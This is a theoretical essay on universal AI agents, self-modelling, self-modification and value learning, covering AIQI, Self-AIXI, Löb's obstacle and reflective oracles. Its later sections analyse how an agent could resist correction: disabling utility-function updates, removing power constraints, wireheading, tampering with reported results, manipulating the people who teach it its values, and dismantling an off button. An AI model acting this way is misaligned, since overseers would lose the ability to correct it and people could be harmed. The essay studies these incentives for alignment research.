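The same idea repairs the proof. A Bayesian learner with a grain of truth comes to predict accurately whatever its own behaviour makes probable. If the agent never goes right, its predictions about what would happen if it did can stay wrong forever without making its overall predictions any worse. With random exploration, every sequence of k actions has a probability of at least (τ/n)ᵏ, where n is the number of possible actions. If τ is 0.1 and there are two actions, any three actions in a row have a probability of at least 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000. A lasting error about what follows them would therefore add to the agent's overall error.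 Since the overall error shrinks to zero, the error about these three actions must shrink too.

The agent therefore learns the effects of changing any single action, including in situations that it would reach only by following a better plan. Kim and Lee show that the agent is nearly optimal if it could gain almost nothing from such a change at any point along the best plan for the next L steps. Its loss after those L steps is at most γᴸ. This argument doesn't need the off-policy condition, although Self-AIXI's class still has to contain its own policy. The agent falls slightly short of the optimum because it never stops taking random actions.

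Exploration can be dangerous where mistakes are permanent. Suppose swimming to the other island takes 20 steps, and one wrong action drowns the agent. If τ is 0.1 and there are two actions, the agent takes the wrong one 5% of the time, so its chance of surviving the crossing is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. Drowning is consistent with the optimality theorems, which only concern how the agent performs relative to the best policy from its present situation onwards. A drowned agent can gain nothing more, so it is trivially optimal. Catt and colleagues cite a proof that agents which meet some strong standards of this kind "die with certainty".

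### AIQI

Self-AIXI no longer searches for the best future plan, but it still needs an environment model to work out what its predicted actions would lead to. AIQI does not use an environment model, and Kim and Lee present it as the first agent of this kind proved to be near-optimal in such general environments.

AIQI learns with return-predictors. A return-predictor takes a possible next action and the history so far, with some earlier returns inserted, and assigns a probability to each return that might follow. Kim and Lee multiply the discounted sum of rewards by 1 − γ, so that every return lies between 0 and 1, and round the result down to a multiple of 1/M. If M is 10, the possible returns are 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on, up to 0.9.

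AIQI starts with a class of return-predictors and a weight for each. Whenever it learns from a return, it multiplies each weight by the probability that the predictor gave to that return, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. For example, if two predictors have equal weights, and one gave the actual return a probability of 0.6 while the other gave it 0.2, their new weights are 0.75 and 0.25. To choose an action, AIQI averages the predictions using these weights, calculates the expected return of each action, and takes the action with the highest. With probability τ, it chooses an action at random instead.

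Kim and Lee prove two optimality theorems. The first is that in every environment of a given class, AIQI's value eventually comes within any chosen tolerance ε of the best possible value, with probability 1. AIXI has no such guarantee, since no agent without randomness can achieve this in general for a tolerance below 1/4 (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011). The second is that AIQI also comes within ε of AIXI's value in a mixture of those environments.

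Both theorems require a grain of truth, which means that AIQI's class of predictors has to contain the one that gives the true probabilities of its returns. Those probabilities depend on how AIQI itself will act. Kim and Lee satisfy this condition with reflective oracles, as Wyeth and colleagues did for Self-AIXI. The theorems also restrict the agent's settings. If γ is 0.9 and ε is 0.1, AIQI may explore on at most one step in 1,000, and it has to distinguish at least 1,000 possible returns and count rewards over 66 steps. It also needs at least 104 separate predictors that take turns. Waiting for returns to be complete requires only 66, and the proof uses the 38 extra steps to examine plans that differ from the agent's usual behaviour.

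The theorems give no useful estimate of how long the agent would take to do well. With these settings and two actions, the proof applies only once a measure of the agent's prediction error has fallen below about 10⁻¹²⁹. An agent might do well long before that, but the theorem doesn't show that it will. Kim and Lee also built a computable version and tried it on three small games. This version used no extra predictors, so the experiment doesn't test the theorem's conditions.

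AIQI can also fail when it learns from someone else's behaviour. Kim and Lee prove this with a game much like the left-or-right one. In one version, a safe first action gives a reward of 0.2, while a risky one gives a reward of 1 if the right action follows it and 0 otherwise. Another agent plays the game, and after the risky action it takes the right one only one time in ten. From this record, AIQI estimates that the risky action is worth half as much as the safe one, so it prefers the safe one. AIXI would learn the rules from the same record and plan to do better.

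This matters for Hibbard's proposal that designers should force upgrades on an agent during training. If the designers also choose what the agent does after each upgrade, its record will show how well they used the new hardware. The agent might use it much better or much worse than they did.

Learning from past returns is also risky when other agents are learning at the same time. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) criticises standard reinforcement learning without an environment model for improving a policy on past data as if the world would stay the same. This criticism applies less to AIQI, because its return-predictors use the whole history and can represent returns that change over time. Kim and Lee prove that if several AIQI agents interact and each has a grain of truth about the others, each eventually responds almost as well as possible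 to the others.

### How the three agents compare

| Agent | What it predicts | How far ahead | Proved result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hibbard's agent | The observed value of its next action | No fixed limit; it scales recent values to make up for missing utilities | A finite search finds the highest-scoring model |
| Self-AIXI with exploration | Its own actions and the observations that follow | All future steps, with discounting | Eventually near-optimal, if its policy is in its own class |
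| AIQI | The return of its next action | H steps | Eventually near-optimal, if the true return-predictor is in its class |

Hibbard's agent resembles AIQI more than Self-AIXI, because it predicts a total directly and doesn't simulate its own future actions. But AIQI's theorems don't apply to it. Hibbard's agent always takes the action with the highest prediction, so it can remain in the left-or-right trap unless it happens to predict a high value for trying something new. It also adopts a single best-scoring program, which can be the wrong one. AIQI instead keeps a weight for every return-predictor in its class, and its proof requires that the true one never lose all its weight.

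Adding exploration and a mixture of programs to Hibbard's design would remove these two differences. The agent could also wait until its observed values had settled, as AIQI does. But the proof for AIQI assumes that a reward stays the same once the agent has received it. In Hibbard's book, the utility function keeps changing, so the agent can later give a different utility to the same past event. The values it has learned to predict may then differ from those it would calculate with its current utility function.

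## Can an agent contain a model of itself without contradiction?

The first version of Hibbard's agent seems to have a circular definition. The agent calculates its observed values from its utility function, and computes that function from the internal states of its learned model. But it learns the model from an extended history that already includes the observed values.

Hibbard avoids the circularity by computing utility from the model of an earlier time step. At step 100, the agent uses its model from step 99 to compute utilities and observed values, and then learns a new model from them. The model from step 99 depended in the same way on the one from step 98, and so on back to a first model, which the designers could supply. Every quantity depends only on earlier ones, so the agent can always calculate the next one.

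The delay doesn't guarantee that the results converge. Suppose two programs, A and B, explain the agent's observations equally well, but whichever one the agent uses to compute its utilities, the resulting observed values fit the other better. The agent then alternates between A and B, and its utility function changes each time. Such a close tie might be rare, but the definitions don't exclude it.

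The version in Hibbard's book removes the circularity altogether, because the agent learns its environment model from actions and observations alone and keeps a separate model of its observed values. The value model affects the environment model only through the actions the agent takes, as in any agent that learns from its own experience.

### Exact and approximate self-models

Size is another worry, because a complete model of an agent would have to include the agent's model of itself, which would include another model, and so on without end. Hibbard answers in the book that an agent with a limited history and limited resources learns only approximate models of itself and its environment.

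An agent can contain a complete description of itself, because a programmer can write a program that has access to its own full source code. But if the program runs that code to find out what it will do, the copy reaches the same point and starts another copy, so none of them ever finishes. An approximate model avoids this. For example, the rule that upgrades raise the agent's score takes only a few bits to store, and using it doesn't involve running the agent.

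But an approximate model can be wrong in ways that more data won't correct. Suppose an agent predicts whether it will go left or right, and then always does the opposite. Its prediction is false every time, however much it learns. Hibbard's agent isn't built to defy its predictions, and its model takes the next action as an input instead of predicting it. But the value of that action depends on the agent's later choices, which depend on its later predictions, so the agent might have to anticipate its own predictions to predict that value well. Hibbard's answer shows that an agent can have an approximate self-model, but not that it can learn an accurate one.

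### Löb's theorem and trust in successors

The problem is more severe for an agent that requires proof. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) studies agents that approve the construction of successors much like themselves, with similar goals. "Tiling" refers to the resulting repeating pattern.

Suppose a parent agent and its successor both reason in a formal theory T, which includes ordinary arithmetic. The successor acts only if it finds a proof in T that its action is safe. Before building the successor, the parent wants to prove that whatever the successor does will be safe. The parent knows that T will contain a safety proof for any action the successor takes, but it still has to infer "this action is safe" from "T proves that this action is safe".

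Anyone who trusts T would accept that step, but the parent has to prove it within T. By Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, T can prove "if T proves S, then S is true" only if T also proves S. So the parent can justify the step only for actions that it can already prove safe by itself. If T proved this implication for every statement S, it would prove every statement, including 0 = 1.

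The parent could instead check each of the successor's actions in advance, but it would then have to know what the successor will do. An agent usually can't predict the choices of a successor that reasons better than it does, and better reasoning is a main reason to build a successor. The parent therefore has to base its trust on general properties of the successor, without predicting each choice. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) calls this requirement the Vingean principle, a name it takes from Yudkowsky and Herreshoff.

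The parent could instead use a stronger theory, made by adding to T an axiom that whatever T proves is true. It can then approve a successor that uses T. But that successor can't approve another one that uses T, so each generation has to use a weaker theory than the one before.

Hibbard's agent avoids the obstacle by predicting from its record that an upgrade will raise its values, without trying to prove anything about its future versions. The prediction can be wrong. Demski and colleagues look for firmer results about agents that reason with probabilities. They credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for such reasoning, and they sketch proofs that some agents would never strictly prefer to modify themselves.

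The easiest proof concerns an agent that chooses its whole policy at once, and it assumes that utility depends only on the agent's outward behaviour. Such an agent can get any benefit of self-modification by behaving in the new way from the start. But because it makes every choice in one calculation, one version of it never has to trust another.

For an agent that chooses one action at a time, Demski and colleagues need a further assumption about how its choices fit together. In one of their examples, an experimenter asks an agent to press a red or a green button, erases its memory, and asks again, telling it that this is the second time. The agent gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks there is an 80% chance that its other choice is red, then red is worth $4 and green is worth $2, so it presses red, which is the same trap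 as in the left-or-right game. The proof assumes that the agent is never in such a trap. Demski and colleagues call this assumption "bold and unjustifiable" and go on to look for more realistic ones.

### Does a finite universe remove the problem?

Hibbard replied to Yudkowsky and Herreshoff that an agent in our universe doesn't need a theory with infinitely many numbers. If the universe can hold at most 10¹²⁰ bits, it has a finite number of possible states. If the length of histories is also limited, there are finitely many possible histories, policies, utility functions and agent programs.

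In a finite theory, "every history has property P" means "the first history has P, and the second has P", and so on to the last. Replacing all general statements in this way leaves only simple statements joined by "and", "or" and "not". A finite calculation can determine whether any such combination is true. The theory is therefore consistent, and it settles every question that can be stated in it. Löb's theorem doesn't apply, because the theory doesn't include ordinary arithmetic.

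This is correct as mathematics, but an agent inside the universe couldn't do the calculation. A world of n bits has 2ⁿ possible states. Even if an agent could use all 10¹²⁰ bits of the universe as memory, with one bit for each state, it could list the states of a world of at most 398 bits, about the size of a 50-character line of text.

The agent could use general rules instead of listing every case, but it would then need a reason to trust those rules in a successor. Limiting the length of proofs isn't enough to remove the obstacle, because a version of Löb's theorem also holds for reasoners with that limit if their theory includes arithmetic.

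Even unlimited memory wouldn't let an agent settle every question in time. Suppose it had a machine that could answer any question about the universe within one second. The agent could ask which way it will turn in two seconds, read the answer, and turn the other way. The question has a true answer, but the machine can't give it to this agent in time. In Hibbard's finite theory, only an observer outside the universe with far greater resources can settle all questions. Hibbard suggests that inaccurate models and limited memory and speed are more serious problems for real agents than the logical ones.

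### When an agent is missing from its own hypotheses

An agent that learns with probabilities doesn't need to prove that it is right, but the truth has to be among its hypotheses. Suppose it considers every policy that a program can compute in 1,000 operations. Finding the best response to them requires the agent to take many such programs into account, which usually takes more than 1,000 operations. Its own policy is then not among those it considers. Raising the limit to a million operations usually doesn't help, because the agent's own calculation becomes longer as well.

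The same thing happens even with unlimited computing time. AIXI's hypotheses are all the computable environments, but AIXI itself is uncomputable, so they don't include a world that contains a second AIXI agent. If each agent tried to simulate the other, the first would simulate the second simulating the first, and so on, and neither would finish.

Some small classes of policies avoid the problem. Wyeth and colleagues describe an example by Kalai and Lehrer based on the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each player gains by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Each policy in the class cooperates until a particular round or until either player defects, whichever comes first, and then defects forever. A patient player who expects the other to defect first in round 10 does best by defecting from round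 9, and this policy is also in the class. But the class covers only one known game. The class of all possible policies is too large for a player to give each one a positive probability.

### Reflective oracles

Wyeth and colleagues use a class between these extremes, consisting of the policies that a program can compute with a reflective oracle. The program can query the oracle about whether some program T outputs a given symbol with probability greater than p. T can use the same oracle, so a program can also make queries about itself. The oracle returns yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below p, and it can return either at random if the probability is exactly p.

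The random answers prevent a contradiction. Suppose T can output only "left" or "right". It queries whether it outputs "left" with a probability above one half, and then outputs the opposite of what the answer implies.

- If the oracle always answers yes, T never outputs "left", so the answer is wrong.
- If the oracle always answers no, T always outputs "left", so the answer is wrong again.
- If the oracle answers yes half the time, T outputs "left" half the time. The probability is then exactly one half, so the rules allow a random answer.

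The oracle also deals with programs that might run forever. If T outputs "left" with probability 0.3 and "right" with probability 0.5, it fails to finish with probability 0.2. The oracle divides that 0.2 between the two outputs, so its probability for "left" is between 0.3 and 0.5. A program can estimate this probability by asking the oracle whether it is above 0.5, then whether it is above the middle of the remaining range, and so on. Ten questions narrow the range to about 0.001.

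Wyeth and colleagues use a fixed-point theorem to prove that such an oracle exists. Any set of answers determines how the programs behave, and that behaviour determines which answers would be correct. The theorem guarantees that at least one set of answers is correct for the behaviour it produces. Hibbard's agent has no such guarantee, so it could alternate between programs A and B. It always adopts one program outright. If it averaged over both, and the weights changed smoothly with the utilities, some pair of weights would produce utilities that give those same weights.

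With the oracle, an agent no longer has to be more complex than the policies it considers, because both the agent and every policy in the class can use the oracle to compare the values of two actions. Wyeth and colleagues prove that Self-AIXI, which uses predictions of its own later actions to choose its next one, can therefore have its own policy in its class. In one version of the result, only the policies use the oracle. But no program can list all the environments that a computer can calculate to any chosen precision, so the agent can't average over exactly that set. In a second version, the environments can use the oracle too, and the agent can average over all of them. This gives Self-AIXI its grain of truth, though the proof that it does as well as AIXI still depends on the off-policy condition.

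Older theorems seemed to rule out this construction. John Nachbar showed that players can't both predict each other and respond well if their class of policies meets certain conditions. One condition is that for every random policy, the class includes a deterministic policy that always takes an action the random policy is reasonably likely to take. The oracle class doesn't meet this condition. With two possible actions, it includes a policy that works through a list of all programs, at each step using the oracle to predict the next program's action and doing the opposite. Every deterministic policy in the class is on the list, so each one eventually takes an action that this policy never takes at that step.

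No computer can run a reflective oracle. A program can approximate some of them more and more closely, but it can't compute how close each approximation is. There are also many reflective oracles, because they can divide missing probabilities differently. Wyeth and colleagues find it hard to justify the assumption that separate agents would use the same one. The assumption is more reasonable for a single agent that models both itself and its environment, and the real environment doesn't have to use an oracle.

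### One model or two

Because Self-AIXI keeps its beliefs about itself and its environment separate, learning something about its own policy doesn't change what it believes about the environment. Meulemans and colleagues propose agents that model both together. Each hypothesis describes a whole universe, including the agent, its surroundings, and how the agent learns. The agent's own action can then be evidence about what other agents will do.

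Suppose an agent plays the prisoner's dilemma once against a copy of itself. Each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 5 and the other gets 0. An agent with separate models believes the copy will cooperate with probability p, whichever choice the agent makes. Cooperating has an expected payoff of 3p and defecting has 1 + 4p, which is always higher, so the agent defects. An agent with a joint model might believe that the copy will make the same choice as the agent with probability s. Cooperating then has an expected payoff of 3s and defecting has 5 − 4s, so the agent cooperates if s is above 5/7, or about 0.71.

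Philosophers call the second way of choosing evidential decision theory, because the agent treats its action as evidence about the world. Causal decision theory considers only what the action causes, and it recommends defecting even against an exact copy. Meulemans and colleagues take the evidential side in this much older debate on the grounds that real agents often resemble each other, as when developers run many copies of one AI model.

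They also show that an agent that gives simpler universes more weight would expect such resemblance before seeing any evidence. Suppose it takes 1,000 bits to describe one agent. Two unrelated agents then take 2,000. But if the second is a copy of the first, a 20-bit instruction to reuse the first description might be enough, for a total of 1,020. If the two universes are otherwise equally simple, the one with the copy gets 2⁹⁸⁰ times the weight of the other. Hibbard's 2014 paper also uses a single model of the agent and its environment, but that model predicts observations and values, while the agents of Meulemans and colleagues predict observations and their own actions.

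Meulemans and colleagues use reflective oracles to give these agents a grain of truth, with hypotheses that include all computable universes. They prove that the agents eventually play almost as well as possible, judged by their own beliefs. Those beliefs could still be wrong about actions an agent doesn't take. An agent that always cooperates never finds out whether the other player would have responded to defection by defecting. If it overestimates how closely the other player resembles it, it might go on cooperating when it could do better by defecting.

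### Agents that the environment computes

Orseau and Ring went further in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012) by removing the boundary between agent and environment. In their framework, the environment runs the agent's program and can replace it with a different one at any step. There are no separate actions or observations, so the history is just a sequence of agents π₁, π₂, π₃ and so on. Its value is:

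v(π₁…πₜ) = Σ ρ(πₜ₊₁ | π₁…πₜ) × [γₜ₊₁ u(π₁…πₜ₊₁) + v(π₁…πₜ₊₁)]

The sum runs over all agents the environment might produce next, ρ gives the probability of each one, and γₜ₊₁ is the discount for that step. The best agent is the initial program π₁ with the highest value among those short enough to fit the available hardware.

This equation can represent damage and self-protection, which the ordinary planning equations leave out. Suppose one program gets a utility of 1 at every step but has a 10% chance per step of being permanently destroyed. Another uses part of its effort to protect itself, so it gets only 0.8 per step but has a 1% chance of destruction. If the discount is 0.9 for the first step and is multiplied by 0.9 at each later step, the first program's value is 0.81/0.19, or about 4.3. The second's is 0.8 × 0.891/0.109, or about 6.5, so the second is the better choice.

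Self-reference causes no difficulty here, because the designer evaluates the programs before any of them runs. But the designer needs to know the 10% and 1% probabilities. Hibbard praises the framework's generality but objects that it gives no way to calculate ρ. The designer has no observations from which to learn these probabilities, and Orseau and Ring acknowledge how little anyone knows about ρ. Nobody can therefore build an agent from their definition of the best agent alone, though this doesn't show that the definition is wrong. Meulemans and colleagues fill this gap with a prior that favours simple universes, which their agents update on a record of actions and observations. Hibbard's agent also learns from such a record.

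## Why might an agent resist updates to its own utility function?

An agent that computes utility from a learned model can measure it only as accurately as the model allows. At first, the agent has a short record and limited computing power, so its utility function only roughly approximates what the designers meant. Hibbard therefore builds improvement into the agent definition, the complete specification of the agent. As the record grows or the computer gets faster, the agent learns a better model and recomputes its utility function from it. The agent also has to follow changes in what people value, since few people today would want to live by the prejudices of past centuries.

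The agent's definition requires it to update its utility function, but the agent chooses its actions to maximise its current utility function. It might therefore calculate that preventing the next update would give it more utility according to the current function. Hibbard describes this as an inconsistency between the agent's utility function and its definition. If the agent stops the updates, it will never correct its early mistakes about what the designers wanted.

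Suppose designers want an agent to keep John Smith healthy, but the closest match for "healthy" in its early model is "free of pain". By that measure, painkillers bring a utility of 0.9 per step. After the present step, an update will give the agent a better measure of health. It will then switch to a treatment that cures him slowly but leaves him in some pain, which the current function scores at only 0.6 per step. The agent could instead spend the present step disabling the update, which brings no utility, and give painkillers from then on. If γ is 0.9, the current function gives these values:

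- Allowing the update is worth 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.6/(1 − 0.9) = 6.3.
- Disabling the update is worth 0 + 0.9 × 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = 8.1.

So the agent disables the update. This is worthwhile only if the agent's discount factor, γ, is above 0.75, and a less patient agent would accept the update. But Hibbard recommends a γ close to 1 so that agents give weight to the long-term consequences of their actions.

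Hibbard's first remedy is to start with a better utility function. In his proposal for learning human values, the designers decide how long the first system observes people, and how much computing power it gets, before the second system starts to act. If John Smith's agent had started with a function that scored the treatment at 0.85, allowing the update would be worth 8.55 and disabling it would still be worth 8.1, so the agent would accept the update. A better starting function reduces the conflict but doesn't remove it, and Hibbard considers his self-modelling agent a better and more general solution.

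### Constraints and other built-in rules

The same conflict can arise with any rule that is part of an agent's definition but not of its utility function. Hibbard gives the example of an agent that maximises utility subject to constraints, which will choose actions that remove the constraints. Suppose a factory agent makes 100 units a day under a limit on its power use, and could make 150 without the limit. If it can disable the limiter by stopping production for one day, it recovers the lost output in two days. The limit restricts the agent's current actions, but its utility function gives it no reason to keep the limit. It would have a reason if its utility fell whenever it used too much power.

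The treatment of people who die is a less obvious case. Suppose one person rates a possible future at 0.8 and another rates it at 0.2, which gives Hibbard's agent an average of 0.5. If the agent left dead people out of the average when planning, it could raise the average to 0.8 by causing the second person's death.

The designers could instead have the agent remove people from the average only after they had died, as a built-in step before it calculates its next action. The agent would then have no reason to cause deaths, but the definition would again change the utility function in a way the agent didn't choose. Hibbard avoids both problems by keeping dead people in the average with a rating of 0. The second person's death would then lower the average to 0.4.

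### Why an ideal agent keeps its utility function

Hibbard also proves, as Proposition 8.1 of his book, that an ideal agent will not choose to modify itself. He considers policies that choose both an action and the policy that will make the next choice. After history h, the policy π chooses a pair ⟨a′, π′⟩. If π′ is the same as π, the agent has left itself unchanged. The value of a policy is then:

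v(π, h) = u(h) + γ v(π′, ha′)

v(π, ha) = Σₒ ρ(o | ha) v(π, hao)

The ideal agent π* always chooses the action and the next policy that together have the highest value. The proof makes three assumptions:

- The environment can affect the agent, or find out about it, only through its actions and observations.
- The agent has enough computing power to calculate these equations exactly.
- The agent replaces its policy only if the new one is strictly better.

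Suppose π* replaced itself with another policy. The new policy would need a higher value than π* after the same action. Since this value is an average over the possible observations, the new policy must do better after at least one of them. The utility at that moment is the same for both policies, so the advantage must come from the next pair the new policy chooses. But π* would choose the best pair available at that point, so no other policy can do better.

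For example, if a replacement would find a winning chess move, π* would already have found it. A real agent with limited computing power might miss the move, so it could benefit from a replacement. The assumption about the environment also matters, because another agent that could read the first agent's program might reward it for adopting a different one.

The proof uses the same utility function u to evaluate every future. A successor with a different utility function can't do better under u and might do worse, so the agent keeps u. It keeps its discount γ for the same reason.

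The proof doesn't cover a built-in update to the utility function, because the agent doesn't choose it. Hibbard makes the same distinction for the environment model. An agent that plans using the belief that a coin is fair can't discover through that planning that it would predict better if it believed the coin was biased. It has to look back at its record of tosses, so the agent's definition has to include a rule for learning from that record.

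By the reasoning behind the proposition, an agent that can foresee and prevent an update to its utility function has a motive to prevent it. The update would hand its future decisions to a policy with a different utility function, and no such policy can do better by the agent's current function than the policy it already has. Whether the agent acts on this motive depends on how much utility it would lose by accepting the update and how much it would give up to prevent it.

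### Three ways to judge a future with a different utility function

The John Smith agent resists because it predicts what it will do after the update and judges the results by its current utility function. An agent could make this calculation differently. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, compare three kinds of agent:

- A hedonistic agent judges each future situation by the utility function it will have by then.
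- An ignorant agent judges the future by its current utility function and assumes that its current policy will go on choosing its actions.
- A realistic agent also uses its current utility function, but it takes into account that a modification will change its later actions.

One example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface. Because of a bug, it can submit a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. Suppose each step is a whole game, a win brings a utility of 1, the agent wins 60% of its games, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. Submitting the command during the current game would not affect that game. In later games, the agent would have no reason to play well and would win only 5% of the time.

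| Agent | Value of making the change | Value of leaving the function alone | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 10 | 6 | Makes the change |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 | Indifferent |
| Realistic | 1.05 | 6 | Leaves it alone |

Everitt and colleagues prove that for a hedonistic agent, adopting a utility function that always returns 1 is an optimal choice. In the worst case, the agent would then care only about surviving to enjoy its utility and might be hard to stop. An ignorant agent has no reason either to modify itself or to avoid a modification that would ruin its later performance, so it might damage itself by accident.

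Only the realistic way makes self-modification harmless. If the agent's initial policy is optimal by this measure, every policy it later adopts will also act optimally according to the original utility function. This improves on Hibbard's proposition, which assumes that the agent changes only for a strict improvement. A realistic agent can choose freely among equally good options, and it might rewrite its program to run faster, but it won't adopt a policy that makes its actual choices worse. Its utility function doesn't have to penalise self-modification for this to hold.

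The theorem assumes that the agent knows what each modification would do, and it covers only the situations the agent actually reaches. It also doesn't rule out the agent tampering with its observations. The chess agent would leave its utility function alone, but it might still alter the chess program to report wins, much as an agent might use the delusion box.

"Harmless" also means harmless according to the original utility function. If the designers made a mistake in that function, a realistic agent will resist their attempts to correct it. Everitt and colleagues add that if value learning works by changing the initial utility function, the agent will want to modify itself to stop learning.

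They see the same risk for exploration. Random actions can keep an agent from getting stuck with a wrong model of the world, but they usually lower its expected utility, so a realistic agent might remove the rule that makes it explore. Whether the agent keeps that rule would then depend on the same beliefs that exploration is meant to correct.

### Many utility functions in one

An agent can also learn about utility without replacing its utility function. Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, proposed an agent that considers a set of possible utility functions and weights each by its probability given the interaction history:

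u′(h) = Σᵤ P(u | h) u(h)

As the history grows, the weights P(u | h) change, and so does what the agent tries to achieve. But Hibbard points out that u′ is itself a utility function. It assigns one number to each history by a rule that never changes. Similarly, a program that plays better chess as it gains experience can follow a fixed policy, because a policy can respond differently to different histories.

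The forum post *Value learners & wireheading* illustrates Dewey's design with a drone that delivers a sandwich to someone who may be at home or at work. Suppose the two places are equally likely, a correct delivery is worth 1, and finding out where the person is subtracts 0.1. If the drone judges every future with its present weights, delivering to either place is worth 0.5 whatever it learns. Finding out first is then worth 0.4 and guessing is worth 0.5, so the drone guesses. If it instead judges each future with the weights it will have in that future, finding out first is worth 0.9, so it checks before delivering.

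An agent that uses the second calculation, the one with u′, has a reason to keep learning. By Proposition 8.1, it now protects the learning rule, because the rule is part of its utility function. If the designers had instead programmed the drone to maximise one function and later switch to another, it might have resisted the switch, even if the two designs would behave identically when left alone.

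This suggests that Hibbard could also remove the conflict by writing his changing utility function as a single fixed one. The agent would judge each possible future using the model it would have learned by then and the ratings people would give then. But it could then raise its utility by changing the people. Hibbard gives the example of an agent that performs brain surgery on someone so that the person rewards it whether or not it helps him.

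Hibbard therefore has the agent use its model of people as they are now to rate future events. If a person rates the future with surgery at 0.1, the agent has a reason to avoid the surgery. But people's values will also change for good reasons, and when the agent updates its utility function to follow them, it has to abandon the function it has been maximising. Using present ratings protects people from manipulation, but it may conflict with these later updates.

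### Manipulating what will be learned

An agent that learns its utility function from people can influence what they teach it. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, describes an agent that learns by asking people questions. It could choose whom to ask, wait until they were tired, ask leading questions, or bribe or threaten them. He calls this motivated value selection because the agent's current preferences influence its later ones.

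His example is an agent that doesn't know whether baking cakes or killing people is good, and gives each possibility a probability of 0.5. Each cake or death is worth 1 if it is the good option and 0 otherwise. The agent has time to bake one cake or cause three deaths. It can first ask which is good, and it will accept the answer.

If the agent judges its later actions by its present probabilities, a cake is worth 0.5 and three deaths are worth 1.5. It expects asking to lead to either outcome with equal probability, for an average of 1. Without asking, it would cause three deaths and get 1.5, so it doesn't ask. This is the mistake the drone made when it guessed. An agent that avoids it chooses the action a that maximises:

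Σ_w P(w | e, a) Σᵤ P(C(u) | w) u(w)

Here w is a possible world, e is the agent's evidence so far, and C(u) is the claim that u is the correct utility function. Each world now has its own probabilities for the utility functions. In the world where the answer is "cake", the cake is worth 1, and in the world where the answer is "death", the three deaths are worth 3. Asking is worth 2 on average, so the agent asks.

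But the agent can still avoid learning. Suppose it can predict that the answer will be "cake". If it asks, it will bake one cake, worth 1. If it doesn't ask, its probabilities stay at 0.5 and it can cause three deaths, worth 1.5, so it chooses not to ask. If it could instead bake three cakes but cause only one death, asking would be worth 3 and not asking would be worth 1.5, so it would give up as much as 1.5 to hear the answer.

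Armstrong adds a second condition to prevent this, which he calls conservation of expected ethics. No action may change the probability that the agent expects to give a utility function later:

E[P(C(u) | a)] = P(C(u)), for every utility function u and every action a

Here E is the agent's present expectation. Asking can still change the agent's mind, as long as it can't predict the direction of the change. If the agent were certain it would hear "cake", it would already have to give the cake a probability of 1, so it could gain nothing by not asking.

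Even this is not enough if an answer combines facts with values. Suppose the agent doesn't yet know whether it can make three cakes or three deaths, though it will find out before it acts. It can make only one of the other. Without advice, it will choose whichever it can make three of, with an expected utility of 1.5. If someone reliable tells it that the right option is the harder one, it will make only one of something, worth 1. It therefore prefers not to hear this. Yet the probability that cakes are good is 0.5 before and after the advice, so the condition holds. Armstrong strengthens it to cover every fact f:

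E[P(C(u) | f, a)] = P(C(u) | f)

The agent can't satisfy this condition and still benefit from ignorance. If it would conclude that deaths are wrong after learning that they are easy and hearing the advice, it has to reach the same conclusion after learning only that they are easy. Armstrong says it isn't clear how to build such an agent, and that the condition might be too strong to be useful.

Whether the condition holds depends on what the agent is uncertain about. The drone is uncertain about a fact it can't influence, since checking the person's location doesn't move the person. If it could predict the result of the check, it would already know where to go. In Armstrong's example, the agent knows what answer it would hear but doesn't change its probabilities until it hears it. The answer therefore works more like an event that makes something right than like evidence about what is right,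 so an agent that updates this way has a reason to control that event.

Uncertainty about utility can remove the conflict if the agent treats what it learns as evidence about something its actions can't change. But the agent would still resist changes that its learning rule doesn't cover. For example, if the drone considers only home and work, the designers would have to change u′ itself to add the person's gym later. The drone would resist that change because its current u′ gives no value to a delivery to the gym.

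### An agent that doesn't mind the change

Armstrong also proposes an agent that moves from one utility function to another without trying to prevent or cause the change. It begins by maximising u. When it receives a signal to adopt v, its utility becomes:

v − E(v | u → v) + E(u | u → u)

The signal passes through a device with a tiny chance of blocking it permanently. The notation u → v means the signal gets through, and u → u means the device blocks it. The formula subtracts the total the agent expects from v after the change and adds the total it would have expected from u without the change. Constants from earlier changes stay in the sum.

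Suppose John Smith's agent expects a total of 9 from painkillers if its utility function never changes. After the update, it expects a total of 8 from the treatment, measured by the new function v. Its utility after the change is therefore v − 8 + 9, which it expects to be 9. Since it expects 9 either way, it has no reason to spend a step disabling the update. Once the update has happened, the −8 and +9 are constants, so the agent does whatever maximises v.

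The adjustment works even if the agent can influence which function it gets. A function that is easier to satisfy gives a larger expected total, but the formula subtracts the same amount. Armstrong proves that the agent maximises u before the change and v after it, and gains nothing by blocking or encouraging the change. The proof holds only if the agent can produce a limited amount of utility.

The agent plans as if its present utility function will last forever, even though it knows that it won't. In this it resembles the ignorant agent, and it can make similar mistakes. Suppose it can help John Smith now for a gain of 4, or wait for a gain of 5, both measured by its current function. The update will arrive while it waits. It chooses to wait, because it would get 5 if its function never changed. After the update, it no longer wants to do what it was waiting for, so it gets neither gain.

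For the same reason, the agent would give up any amount of what it will value later for a slight gain under its current utility function. John Smith's agent might use up the supplies needed for his treatment if that made the painkillers work a little better. The designers could add a preference for learning, but the agent would then no longer be indifferent, and the designers would have to weigh the benefit of that preference against the new incentive to manipulate what the agent learns.

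An indifferent agent also has no reason to protect the mechanism that updates its utility function. Armstrong notes that an agent indifferent to its off button might dismantle the button if it needed the parts. The agent might also build helper agents without the updating rule, which would keep pursuing the old utility function after it had adopted the new one.

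## Does learning the updating procedure remove the conflict?

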